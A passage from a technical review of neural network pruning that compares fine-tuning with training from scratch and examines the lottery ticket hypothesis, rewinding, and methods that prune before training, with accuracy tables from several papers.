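Wang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Isometry*, argued that the assumption is wrong. Dynamical isometry is a property of networks that train easily. A small change in the input changes the output by about the same amount, so signals neither fade nor explode as they pass through the layers. They measured this with the singular values of the matrix that relates small input changes to output changes. These values should be close to 1. Pruning lowered their average, and heavier pruning lowered it more. Training slowly restored it, so a pruned network needs more or larger training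 steps than people had been giving it.

They then repeated the ResNet-34 experiment on ImageNet:

| Training of the pruned ResNet-34 | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned 20 epochs, rate fixed at 0.001 | 72.91% | 72.50% |
| Fine-tuned 90 epochs, rate fixed at 0.001 | 72.94% | 72.58% |
| Fine-tuned 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.001 | 73.88% | 73.61% |
| Fine-tuned 90 epochs, rate falling from 0.01 | 73.88% | 73.67% |
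| From scratch, 120 epochs | 73.62% | 73.33% |

With the better schedules, fine-tuning beats scratch training, and Wang and colleagues conclude that pruning has value after all. They attribute the improvement mainly to a larger learning rate, but starting at 0.01 instead of 0.001 added at most 0.06 points, while letting the rate fall during fine-tuning added about a full point. If Liu and colleagues kept the low rate fixed, this also explains why they saw no benefit on CIFAR when they fine-tuned for up to four times as long.

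The starting learning rate matters more when pruning is heavy. After 95% of its filters were removed (a filter is the set of weights that produces one channel), a ResNet-34 on a 100-class subset of ImageNet reached 70.5% accuracy when fine-tuning started at a rate of 0.001 and 77.8% when it started at 0.01. With 180 more epochs, the run that started at 0.001 reached 77.3%. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Why is the State of Neural Network Pruning so Confusing?*, take this to mean that a larger rate mostly helps the network reach the same accuracy sooner.

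The 2021 reply also compares networks with unequal training budgets. Version B needs about three quarters of the parent's arithmetic per image, so training it from scratch for 120 epochs takes about as much compute as training the parent for 90. The fine-tuned network used roughly 1.7 times as much in total, because it had the parent's training and then 90 epochs of its own, and it led by only about a third of a percentage point. The 2023 paper reports that one extra drop in the learning rate, from 0.001 to 0.0001, adds 0.5 to 0.8 points on ImageNet. The scratch networks in the reply had that drop and Liu and colleagues' did not, which may be why the pruned shape trained from scratch now beat the standard parent's 73.23%. Since this one change to the schedule can affect accuracy by more than the gap in dispute, the gap is weak evidence that fine-tuning is better.

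Pruning did better in a wider sweep by Wang and colleagues, who pruned ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 by amounts from 10% to 95%. Fine-tuning with the better of two schedules beat training from scratch in eleven of twelve cases. The leads were between 0.3 and 0.8 points at pruning levels up to 70%, and 2.8 and 1.6 points at 95%. The exception was ResNet-18 at 90%, where training from scratch won by more than three points. (They give 95% in the text, but the table shows 90%.) They repeated that run, got much the same result and called it an outlier.

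They also revisited a 2018 study by Crowley and colleagues, which had reached the same conclusion as Liu and colleagues on CIFAR-10. A new schedule raised the accuracy of one pruned network with about 500,000 parameters from 92.2% to 94.3%. A network with the same kind of shape had reached 93.7% from scratch, but that figure came from the original study, so only the pruned network got the improved schedule. The best ordinary small dense network of this size in that study also reached 93.7%. The shape found by pruning therefore gave almost no advantage here, while the inherited weights, or the extra training that came with them, added about half a point.

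None of this rescues scratch training in the unstructured case. Better fine-tuning there could only widen the pruned network's lead.

### Equal epochs and equal compute

The 2023 paper is the more careful of the two, and its conclusion is milder. Wang and colleagues removed a predefined share of filters from the first convolution in each block of ResNet-34, trained on the 100-class subset, and averaged at least three runs. Scratch training took 120 epochs. They compared it with pruning under three rules:

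- **Same schedule.** The network starts at full size and loses its filters partway through, and the learning rate carries on as if nothing had happened.
- **Same epochs.** The large network trains for 30 epochs, loses its filters, and trains for 90 more with the learning rate put back to its starting value of 0.1.
- **Same compute.** This works like the previous rule, but the large network trains for fewer than 30 epochs, so that the whole run costs no more than scratch training.

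| Filters removed | Scratch | Same schedule, best pruning time | Same epochs | Same compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.68% | 84.24% | 85.27% | 85.45% |
| 50% | 82.90% | 83.87% | 85.48% | 84.85% |
| 70% | 82.45% | 82.93% | 83.83% | 83.64% |
| 90% | 79.37% | 80.41% | 81.56% | 79.65% |
| 95% | 76.67% | 77.64% | 79.57% | 75.79% |

Under the same schedule, pruning beats training from scratch by half a point to a point of accuracy, which Wang and colleagues call marginal. The pruning result is the best of six pruning times, so this slightly overstates the lead. At equal epochs, the lead grows to between 1.4 and 2.9 points. At equal compute, it remains at pruning ratios up to 70% but disappears at 90% and 95%.

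The larger leads probably come in large part from the restart. The pruned network trained at the highest learning rate for 30 epochs before pruning and 30 after, while the scratch network had only 30 in total. Even in the 10% row, where pruning removed very little, the pruned network beat the dense parent's 84.56% by 0.7 points. The simplest explanation is that the restarted schedule is better for any network of about this size. Wang and colleagues admit that scratch training might also improve if someone searched for a better schedule, and that this kind of competition "can be endless".

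The equal-compute column has a different weakness in its bottom rows, where the large network was barely trained before it was pruned. To stay within budget, it could train for only about four epochs before losing its filters at 90%, and for two or three at 95%. Nobody in this exchange ran the opposite test, in which the parent trains fully and the scratch network gets all the compute used for pruning and fine-tuning, with equally careful tuning on both sides.

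For structured pruning of ordinary image networks, I think most of the dispute comes down to training schedules and budgets. Liu and colleagues wrongly concluded that fine-tuning a pruned network is generally no better than training it from scratch, because their experiments put fine-tuning at a disadvantage. Their critics have shown that fine-tuning has a modest advantage at light and moderate pruning, usually under a percentage point when the schedules are similar, but they have not shown that this advantage would remain if the budgets were fully matched. Even without it, as Liu and colleagues say, pruning is quicker for someone who already has the trained parent network or needs networks in several sizes.

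The evidence is mixed for heavily pruned networks. In the 2023 paper's smaller tests, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of its filters removed reached 88.4% accuracy when trained from scratch, but at most 87.6% when fine-tuned with both learning rates and two kinds of schedule.

### Networks that were small to begin with

Pruned ResNets and VGGs may train well from scratch because they are still fairly large. Ye, Gong and colleagues suggested this in *Good Subnetworks Provably Exist* (2020) after testing MobileNets, which have little spare capacity. Their method starts from an empty layer and adds back whichever of the parent's channels lowers the loss most. At about 220 million operations per image, a pruned MobileNetV2 reached 71.6% on ImageNet after fine-tuning and 70.8% when trained from scratch with the Scratch-B budget. At 170 million, the figures were 70.4% and 69.0%. For the smaller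 MobileNetV3, they were 65.8% and 63.2%.

The MobileNetV3 gap is weaker evidence for pruning than it looks. A uniformly narrowed MobileNetV3 of nearly the same size had a published accuracy of 65.4%, compared with the 63.2% that Ye and colleagues got by training the pruned network from scratch. Either pruning had found a bad shape or, more likely, their recipe for training from scratch did not suit the network. The pruned network leads the published one by only 0.4 points. The same comparison for MobileNetV2 gives pruning a more convincing lead of 1.2 points at 220 million operations, although the pruned network had 150 epochs of fine-tuning, which Scratch-B, as Liu and colleagues defined it, does not count.

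Other work since 2018 also tends to favour keeping the weights. In their own experiments, Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning was generally better than training from scratch, and clearly better for a small image Transformer on ImageNet. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods beat training from scratch, especially those that adjust the weights and the mask together during training.

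Ye and colleagues also pruned MobileNetV2s of three different widths down to about 96 million operations each. The network pruned from the full-width parent reached 66.2% accuracy, the one from the three-quarter-width parent 65.6%, and the one from the half-width parent 64.9%.

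## What do lottery tickets show, and what do they leave open?

A heavily pruned network that trains badly from new random weights will often train well from the starting weights of the large network it was pruned from, or from the weights that network had early in training. Researchers have found such subnetworks in both small and large image models. They have not shown that large networks do well because they contain small ones with lucky starting weights, and later work suggests that much of these subnetworks' accuracy comes from training the large network.

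### The hypothesis and the search

Even if a tenth of a network's weights is enough after training, training only that tenth from new random weights usually fails. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, suggested that the cause is the new random weights, not the pattern of connections. They hypothesised that a dense network with random starting weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the whole network's test accuracy when trained alone from those same starting weights, in no more training steps. They call this subnetwork a winning ticket because its connections happened to draw good starting weights.

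The exact version uses the validation loss, which is the loss on held-out examples that tell the experimenter when to stop training. Let θ₀ be the starting weights and m a mask, so that m ⊙ θ₀ is the starting network with the masked weights set to zero. Suppose the dense network reaches its lowest validation loss at step j with test accuracy a, and the subnetwork reaches its own lowest at step j′ with accuracy a′. The hypothesis predicts that some mask exists for which

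j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m keeps far fewer weights than θ₀ has.

Frankle and Carbin searched for such a mask with iterative magnitude pruning, the repeated cycle of training and pruning described earlier. Each round typically removed a fifth of the remaining weights, but they then reset the weights that were left to their values in θ₀ before training again. They left out ImageNet because they had to train each network 15 or more times in a row.

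"The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" first tested LeNet, a small fully connected network, on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. It then tested three small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, called Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 after their number of convolutional layers. Moderate pruning raised accuracy at the stopping point in all four networks.

| Network | Weights in the parent | Sparsity of the most accurate ticket | Gain over the parent |
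|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 266,000 | 86.5% | 0.3 points |
| Conv-2 | 4.3 million | 95.4% | 3.4 points |
| Conv-4 | 2.4 million | 88.9% | 3.5 points |
| Conv-6 | 1.7 million | 73.6% | 3.3 points |

The tickets also learned faster. At 79% sparsity, the LeNet ticket reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner than its parent. Its speed and accuracy fell back to the parent's only at about 96% sparsity, and the convolutional tickets stayed more accurate than their parents up to about 98%.

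The control networks kept each ticket's mask but had new random weights. On LeNet, they started to lose accuracy at 79% sparsity, where the original ticket was half a percentage point more accurate and reached its lowest validation loss 2.5 times as fast. Both networks fitted every training example at that sparsity, so the ticket's higher accuracy came from better generalisation. The mask alone still seemed to help a little, since Conv-2 and Conv-4 with new random weights kept or even improved their accuracy under moderate pruning.

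Frankle and Carbin found that a ticket's weights moved further during training than the other weights did, which is evidence against the idea that tickets train well because their starting weights happen to lie close to their trained values. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found that a ticket still trains well if it keeps only the signs of its starting weights, so the exact values matter less than the lottery image suggests. They also found masks that make an untrained network classify 86% of MNIST digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, where guessing would give about 10%. Choosing which weights to delete can therefore partly substitute for training.

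### The learning-rate dispute

In their first experiments on deeper networks, Frankle and Carbin could not find winning tickets in VGG-19 or a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at the standard learning rate of 0.1. (They called the ResNet ResNet-18, but it was ResNet-20, a much smaller network.) At 0.01 they did find winning tickets, but the best ResNet tickets reached 89.5% accuracy, a percentage point below what the dense network reached at 0.1.

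Liu and colleagues argued that the low learning rate explained the whole disagreement with their own finding that random weights do as well on CIFAR. They pruned a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 to 80% sparsity in one step and trained the result at both rates, averaging five runs:

| Network | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense parent | 91.06% | 93.48% |
| Ticket (original starting weights) | 90.92% | 91.83% |
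| Same mask, new random weights | 89.71% | 91.69% |

At a learning rate of 0.01, the ticket is 1.2 points more accurate than the pruned network with random starting weights, and it nearly matches its parent. At 0.1 the difference shrinks to 0.14 points, less than the variation between runs. Both pruned networks trained at 0.1 are more accurate than either trained at 0.01. But the ticket trained at 0.1 is 1.65 points below its parent, so it doesn't meet the definition of a winning ticket. For structured pruning, the original starting weights gave no clear benefit at either rate.

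Liu and colleagues suggested that a small learning rate leaves the final weights near the starting ones, so the starting weights still matter at the end. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Lottery Ticket Preserves Weight Correlation* by listing the largest weights in each layer before and after training and counting how many were on both lists. If the lists were unrelated, the largest tenth at the start would contain about a tenth of the largest weights at the end. The overlap in ResNet-20 was notably higher at a learning rate of 0.01 than at 0.1. They concluded that tickets appear when the parent is poorly trained. They also report that fine-tuning the trained weights consistently beat resetting them, with the same pruning method and total number of epochs.

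Tickets can also appear at a high learning rate if training builds up to it gradually, which is called warmup, so that conclusion is too strong. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 at 98.5% sparsity. With a rate of 0.1 from the first step, the ticket scored 90.9%, the same mask with new random weights 91.0%, and the dense network 93.7%. With warmup to 0.1, the ticket scored 93.2%, the random weights 90.7%, and the dense network 93.4%. Warmup therefore lowered the dense network's score by only 0.3 points and gave the ticket a 2.5-point lead over the random weights. The ticket's poor result without warmup seems to come from large steps at the very beginning of training.

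### Rewinding to an early step

Frankle and colleagues therefore rewind the surviving weights to their values at step k, early in the dense network's training, instead of resetting them to their values at step 0. The rest of the search stays the same. They no longer call the result a "winning ticket", since its starting weights are no longer random, and they call a subnetwork "matching" if it reaches the dense network's accuracy.

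To find out how late k must be, they devised a test of whether chance events in training still affect where a network ends up:

1. Train a network to step k and make two copies.
2. Train both copies to the end, showing them the data in different random orders.
3. Average the two sets of final weights in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between the two networks, and measure the error at 30 points along it.

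If W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of final weights and E is the error, the barrier between them is

the maximum over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂), minus the mean of E(W₁) and E(W₂),

with α running from 0 to 1. Frankle and colleagues call the network stable from step k if the barrier is below two percentage points. Two stable copies have ended up in the same low-error region, and the name for this is linear mode connectivity.

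At step 0, only LeNet was stable. For the larger networks, the error halfway along the line rose to the level of random guessing, even though both copies had started from identical weights. The starting weights therefore do not settle which solution a large network finds. That happens somewhat later:

| Network and data | Dense network stable from | Pruned, rewound network stable from |
|---|---|---|
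| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 | step 500 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 | step 1,000 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | epoch 18 of 90 | epoch 5 |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | epoch 28 | epoch 6 |

At the high sparsities studied, the pruned networks became matching at about the same point as they became stable, though at lower sparsities the two points can be further apart. Rewinding ResNet-50 to the start of training gave 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the dense network. The same mask with new random weights gave 73.4%, and a random mask gave 73.1%. Rewinding to around epoch 5 instead matched the dense network's accuracy. The experiments show that stability and accuracy are correlated, but they don't show that one causes the other.

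Testing a range of sparsities also explains some of the earlier disagreement. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 matched the full network up to 83% sparsity even with a random mask. Between 83% and 99%, only masks from iterative pruning matched it, and above 99% none did. Liu and colleagues compared tickets with random weights in VGG-16 at 80% sparsity, where almost any subnetwork can match the full network. Frankle and Carbin had made the same reply about VGG-19, where random weights kept up until 80% sparsity and fell well behind after that. ResNet-20 has far less excess capacity, and random masks stopped matching the full network at 20% sparsity.

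But rewinding takes away much of the original promise. Someone who knew the mask could train a ticket from step 0 as a small network on its own. A ticket rewound to epoch 5 also requires training the full network for the first five epochs. The mask comes from training the full network to the end, and whether anyone can find a good mask without that training is a separate problem.

### A stricter test, with a small dense network

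Frankle and Carbin compared tickets with their parents and with reinitialised subnetworks, but not with small dense networks. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, added this control and tightened the rest of the definition. To count as what they call a jackpot ticket, a subnetwork with its original starting weights must meet all of these conditions:

- It is sparse enough to be useful, and it trains for enough epochs.
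- It clearly beats a small dense network of the same depth and parameter count.
- It beats the same mask with new random weights by more than half a point, even when those weights get their own best learning rate.
- It matches the dense parent trained at the same learning rate.
- It matches the dense parent trained at the parent's best learning rate.

"Matching" here means within 0.5 points on CIFAR-10, 1 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 points on ImageNet. A subnetwork that fails only the last condition is classed as a "secondary prize" ticket.

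Ma and colleagues found no clear jackpot in any combination of network and dataset they tested. MobileNet on CIFAR-10 (at 83% sparsity) and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 were borderline. Secondary prizes were common on the CIFAR datasets but absent on ImageNet and its reduced version, Tiny-ImageNet. Most of the earlier winning tickets would have counted as secondary prizes.

The networks failed for different reasons. ResNet-20 has little capacity to lose. At 91% sparsity, its best ticket reached 89.7% accuracy, while the dense network reached 92.4% at its best learning rate. VGG-16 has so much capacity that, at 91% sparsity, both the ticket and the same mask with new random weights matched the dense network. Ma and colleagues suspect that real jackpots need a network that is neither too small nor too large for the task.

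They also showed that short training can easily produce a ticket. With a learning rate of 0.005 and about 78 epochs, as in the original experiments, a dense ResNet-20 reached 88.0% accuracy and its ticket reached 87.1%. Doubling the epochs raised the dense network to 89.6% but the ticket only to 87.4%, so the gap grew from 0.9 to 2.2 points.

Whether a ticket counts as a jackpot depends on the thresholds and on how the weights start out. VGG-16 with warmup, as Frankle and colleagues trained it, comes very close at 98.5% sparsity. Its accuracy of 93.2% is half a percentage point below the best dense result and more than two points above both results with random weights, but the experiment did not include a small dense network. The definition also excludes rewinding, which Ma and colleagues regard as a different subject, although they found that it consistently improved accuracy.

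With rewinding, a ticket clearly beat a small dense network for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. In *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020) trained a dense ResNet-50 to 76.8% accuracy. A rewound ticket at 80% sparsity reached 75.8%, while a small dense network with about as many weights as the ticket reached 72.0%. But for a small convolutional network on MNIST at 95% sparsity, the ticket reached 98.3% and the small dense network 98.2%, both about a point below the parent. For VGG-16 on ImageNet at 80% sparsity, the ticket failed to train and stayed at 0.1%, which is chance for 1,000 classes, while the small dense network reached 61.8%.

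The 3.8-point lead on ResNet-50 agrees with the equal-size comparisons of ordinary pruning and has the same weakness, because the small dense network never had the large network's training. The difference in training is extreme for masks from iterative pruning, which Ma and colleagues count as taking 1,760 epochs to reach about 90% sparsity.

### What a ticket carries over from the large network

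The same mask does much worse with new random weights than with the early weights, so something about combining the mask with those early weights must be useful. Evci and colleagues argue that this combination leads the ticket back to the solution that pruning had already found.

They took a pruned and trained ResNet-50, rewound its surviving weights and trained them again. They also trained networks with the same mask from new random weights. The tickets finished about five times closer to the pruned network, measured by the straight-line distance between weights. On the line from a trained ticket to the pruned network, there was no barrier. From a network with random weights, there was one. Evci and colleagues then compared predictions:

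| Five networks, ResNet-50 at 80% sparsity | Average accuracy | Accuracy when the five are combined | Images classified differently from the pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | 75.7% | 76.3% | 9.4% |
| Same mask, new random weights | 71.2% | 74.1% | 20.3% |
| Separately trained and pruned | 75.7% | 77.8% | 16.2% |

Combining networks helps when they make different mistakes. Combining five tickets gained only half a point, compared with more than two points for five networks that were trained and pruned separately, so the tickets had mostly learned the same thing. Evci and colleagues call the ticket and the pruned network almost identical. That is fair for MNIST, where the two disagreed on under 1% of the digits, but too strong for ImageNet, where disagreement was low but still affected one image in eleven.

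Evci and colleagues compared a ticket with a fresh random draw under the same mask, and on MNIST the ticket started closer to the pruned solution (13.6 against 17.5). This doesn't contradict Frankle and Carbin's finding that ticket weights move far during training, because that finding came from comparing a ticket's weights with the other weights in the same network.

In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked what information the mask contains. Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and fixing some weights at zero confines training to a flat slice of that space. A trained network sits in a region of equally good networks, all reachable from it in a straight line without a rise in error. Paul and colleagues propose that a round of pruning succeeds exactly when the new slice still intersects this region.

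Their evidence comes from ResNets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. At higher sparsities, the networks from two successive pruning rounds were connected without a barrier when both matched the dense network, and a barrier appeared at the sparsity where matching failed. On ImageNet, however, there was a barrier between the earliest and the sparsest matching networks, even though each matching network was connected to its neighbours.

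A mask that points to a good region is useful only if training reaches that region. Paul and colleagues tested whether it does by shifting the rewound weights in a random direction, as far as the next round of pruning would have moved them. Wherever pruning succeeded, training still returned to the same region. This helps explain why rewinding works, since after a few thousand steps the network is already heading for one region and masking does not change which one it reaches.

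The same picture explains why pruning must go in rounds. Suppose the error around the trained network rises like a bowl, with curvature λᵢ in direction i. If the acceptable rise in error is ε, the good region extends a distance rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ) in that direction. Let D be the number of surviving weights and R the distance that deleting some of them moves the network. A random slice is then likely to hit the region only if the fraction deleted, f, satisfies

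f < (1/D) Σ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²).

Flat directions have a large rᵢ and raise the limit. As pruning continues, the bowl gets steeper and the limit falls. The formula predicted well how much random pruning each network could tolerate. Magnitude pruning sometimes went slightly beyond the limit, because small weights tend to lie in flat directions. This crude method therefore partly approximates what Le Cun and colleagues computed from second derivatives in 1989. Retraining between rounds produces new small weights, but fine-tuning at a low learning rate does not, which may be why fine-tuning fails sooner.

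### A toy model that separates the ingredients

Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, chose a task where they could read off what a ticket's weights compute, which nobody can do in ordinary networks. A small network learns a logical formula that is true when at least one of several groups of four inputs is entirely on. Trained neurons develop recognisable sign patterns for these groups, such as four positive signs for "all four are on".

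In the main comparison, every small network has 256 weights in its first layer. The small dense network has 16 neurons with 16 connections each, while the sparse ones have 32 neurons with 8 connections each.

| First layer | Weights | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 16 neurons, dense | 256 | 70.7% |
| 32 neurons, random mask | 256 | 73.6% |
| 32 neurons, ticket from the original starting weights | 256 | 76.7% |
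| 32 neurons, ticket rewound to epoch 10 | 256 | 76.9% |
| 32 neurons, pruned, keeping and retraining the trained weights | 256 | 79.0% |
| 32 neurons, dense | 512 | 77.1% |

Spreading the same number of weights over more neurons adds 2.9 points, using the ticket adds another 3.1, and keeping the trained weights adds 2.3 more. The averages cover five random seeds and three kinds of input encoding, with standard errors of 0.6 to 0.8 points, so the ordering is fairly secure. However, the last step includes extra training, and the wider networks have more weights outside the first layer. No run combines the ticket's mask with new random weights, so the 3.1 points could come from the mask itself or from how well it fits the starting weights.

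The sign patterns suggest that the fit matters. Random masks and ticket masks produced the same number of almost-correct patterns before training. But among the places where a pattern eventually formed, the ticket mask left 69% within one sign of it before training, compared with 55% for the random mask. In one run, an untrained network with a ticket's mask scored 85.6%, which resembles what Zhou and colleagues saw on digits.

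Tickets rebuilt only about half of the parent network's patterns on the same neurons. They often rebuilt a pattern on a different neuron, so in this model they preserve a set of patterns more than a set of particular weights. Bebchuk and Shavit say they have explained tickets for small networks computing logical formulas, and that explaining them in larger models remains a research programme.

### Do large networks win because they hold more tickets?

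The experiments support the claim that many networks contain sparse subnetworks that can match the full network when trained alone. This training starts from step 0 on small tasks or when the initial learning rate is low, and from a slightly later step on ImageNet. Frankle and Carbin also proposed, in what they called an untested conjecture, that training selects and trains a well-initialised subnetwork, and that large networks are easier to train because they contain more candidates. Theorems about subnetworks of random networks don't settle this conjecture either, because they prove that certain subnetworks exist, not that training finds them.

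The conjecture is attractive partly because the number of candidate subnetworks grows very fast with network size. A layer of 100 weights contains about 17 trillion different subnetworks of 10 weights, and a layer of 200 contains about 1,300 times as many. If good starting weights are rare, a large network is far more likely to contain a subnetwork that has them. The conjecture would also explain why Mozer and Smolensky's small networks sometimes failed to learn a solution they were big enough to represent. And it fits the control experiments, in which the same mask with different starting weights learns more slowly and ends up less accurate.

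But the search finds a ticket only after the whole network has trained, so finding one doesn't show whether the subnetwork started with lucky weights or the other weights helped to shape it. The results on larger networks support the second explanation. If the initial weights decided the outcome, tickets should work when rewound to step 0, and on ImageNet they don't. Two copies of the same network should also end up in the same place when trained from the start, but they do so only if the copies are made some way into training. Rewinding seems to recover something that was settled in the dense network's first few epochs.

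A ticket's success when trained alone also doesn't show that the ticket by itself accounted for the dense network's performance. In one of Bebchuk and Shavit's runs, the dense network scored 97.8%. Keeping only the ticket, the largest quarter of the trained weights, cut this to 72.5%. The same quarter reached 96.3% after being reset and trained alone. The ticket could learn the task, but in the dense network it depended on the other weights. This is a single run of a toy model, and large networks at modest sparsity often lose almost nothing when pruned.

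Defenders of lottery tickets can point to work, cited by Frankle and colleagues, in which subnetworks found on one image task also trained well on others. This suggests that the subnetworks contain something general. Evci and colleagues reply that tickets transfer from large datasets to small ones but not the other way round, as with any trained network reused on a new task. They attribute the transfer to the pruned solution and the data used to train it.

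A direct test would have to change the number of good subnetworks without changing the network's size, which seems hard to do. It would not be enough to delete one ticket's connections before training and check whether the rest still learns, because a large network should have other tickets if the conjecture is true. A rival explanation does not depend on lucky subnetworks. In the toy model, a random mask over 32 neurons beat a dense layer of 16 with the same number of first-layer weights.

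## Can a good sparse network be found without training the large one first?

Methods that choose a mask before training lose several points of accuracy on ImageNet, where they do no better than a small dense network. Methods that keep changing the mask during training come much closer to the accuracy of pruning, and can match it by training for several times as long.

These results help to explain why pruned networks do well. If a network that is sparse throughout training generalises as well as a pruned one, then training the dense parent cannot be essential. Such a network would also be useful in practice. Evci and colleagues point out that the size of the largest dense network someone can train limits the size of the sparse networks that pruning can produce.

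### Scoring the weights of an untrained network

Pruning at initialisation scores every weight in an untrained network, deletes the least promising ones and trains the rest. The score can be the weight's magnitude, but three methods use more elaborate scores. Let gᵢ be the gradient for weight wᵢ (how fast the loss changes as that weight changes), and let H be the matrix of the loss's second derivatives.

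- SNIP uses |gᵢwᵢ|, a rough estimate of how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. It removes the lowest scores.
- GraSP tries to keep the gradients large, so that the loss falls quickly once training starts. Deleting a weight changes the squared length of the gradient by about −2wᵢ(Hg)ᵢ. GraSP therefore uses −wᵢ(Hg)ᵢ as its score and removes the highest, since losing those weights should do the gradients no harm.
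- SynFlow uses no data. It replaces all weights with their absolute values, feeds in an input of ones and adds up the outputs to get R. The score is wᵢ times the derivative of R with respect to wᵢ, which measures the total strength of all the paths through that weight. SynFlow removes the lowest scores over 100 rounds, recalculating each time, so that it does not empty a whole layer.

*Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) compared these methods with random pruning and with magnitude pruning after training. The table shows the highest sparsity at which each approach matched the dense network's accuracy.

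| Network and data | Best method before training | Magnitude pruning after training |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 59% | 93.1% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 89.3% | 96.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | No better than random pruning | 73.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | No better than random pruning | 67.2% |

The methods for pruning an untrained network usually beat random pruning in accuracy, but none was best in every case, and plain magnitude pruning before training did surprisingly well. On ImageNet, SNIP reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to 71.2% at 80% sparsity and to 65.7% at 90%. Gradual pruning during training lowers accuracy by only about one point at 80% sparsity and three points at 90%.

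SNIP had looked better in its original paper, partly because the dense networks there were poorly tuned. That paper reported 92.0% accuracy for a VGG-16 with 97% of its weights removed, 0.3 points above the unpruned network's 91.7%. Frankle and colleagues got 92.1% for the pruned network but 93.6% for the unpruned one, so in their experiments pruning lowered accuracy by 1.5 points.

### Shuffling the mask

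If a pruning method has found the right connections, moving them should lower accuracy. Frankle and colleagues tested this by shuffling the mask at random within each layer, which changes the connections but keeps the number of weights per layer. Networks pruned before training lost no accuracy from this, or from drawing new starting weights. Both changes do lower accuracy in networks pruned after training.

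Another test inverted the scores, deleting the weights that each method rated most important. This hurt SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning, as expected, but GraSP did just as well. That casts doubt on the idea that GraSP works by preserving the gradients.

These methods, then, mostly determine how many weights each layer keeps. Magnitude pruning can do this using the random starting weights because their range normally depends on the size of the layer. When the starting weights in every layer were drawn from the same range, magnitude pruning did no better than random pruning. SynFlow's selection of individual weights can even reduce accuracy. It tends to delete whole neurons (52% of them in VGG-16 at 93.1% sparsity, against 11% for SNIP), and on two of the ResNets, shuffling its mask improved accuracy at extreme sparsities.

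Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, reached the same conclusion with a different test. They pruned networks using CIFAR-10 images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained them on the real data. SNIP, GraSP and lottery tickets reset to their original starting weights all did as well as when the real data was used for pruning. Shuffling the lottery tickets' connections within each layer didn't hurt their performance either. These results don't contradict the successful ticket experiments, which used small networks, lower learning rates early in training, or weights rewound to a step after initialisation.

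Su and colleagues then dropped the scores. In their "random tickets", a formula sets the fraction of weights kept in each layer, and the weights to delete are picked at random. In a ResNet with L layers, the fraction kept in layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), except in the final layer, which keeps 30%. With 32 layers, the first keeps about 3.5 times as large a fraction as the sixteenth.

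| ResNet-32 at 98% sparsity | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | 87.9% | 48.0% | 32.1% |
| GraSP | 89.2% | 59.3% | 39.4% |
| Random tickets | 89.1% | 60.1% | 43.9% |
| Dense | 94.6% | 74.6% | 62.9% |

The formula contains some information from trained networks, because Su and colleagues found its general shape by looking at the masks of existing methods, including lottery tickets. But anyone can now apply it without training or scoring anything.

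One method in the tests did depend on the individual weights. It prunes a trained network, keeps the remaining weights at their trained values and repeats the whole learning-rate schedule. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-32 pruned this way to 98% sparsity reached 90.8% accuracy, 1.7 points above the random ticket. Shuffling the trained values among the remaining connections lowered its accuracy to 88.5%. Some of the 1.7 points may come from training twice, but the drop after shuffling shows that the trained values mattered.

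Frankle and colleagues tested whether the problem was the scores themselves or applying them so early. They trained the dense network for a while, pruned it and then ran the full training schedule. SNIP, SynFlow and magnitude pruning all improved the later they were applied, and shuffling began to reduce their accuracy. Random pruning gave the same accuracy whenever it was applied, so the extra training alone does not explain the improvement. But the scores took a long time to become useful. On ResNet-20, magnitude pruning needed 25,000 of about 63,000 steps to match the accuracy of a mask taken from the end of training and applied to the weights at step 1,000.

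### How much the mask has to know

Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, argue that a mask chosen without much information from the data cannot do as well as one that contains a lot of it. Their proof extends an earlier theorem by Bubeck and Sellke about how many parameters a network needs to fit noisy data smoothly. "Smoothly" means that the output doesn't change sharply when the input changes a little. The largest rate of change is the Lipschitz constant, written L here, so a smaller L means a smoother network. With n training examples and d numbers in each input, the argument goes roughly as follows:

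1. Real labels contain some noise. If a network's squared training error is below the noise level by an amount ε, it must have fitted some of that noise, so its outputs correlate with the noise by an amount of order ε.
2. A function fixed before anyone saw the data would correlate with the noise only by chance. For smooth functions of high-dimensional inputs, chance gives about L/√(nd).
3. Training picks the function after seeing the data, which allows more correlation. A result from information theory limits the increase to a factor of about √I, where I is the mutual information between the function and the data, the number of bits that one reveals about the other.
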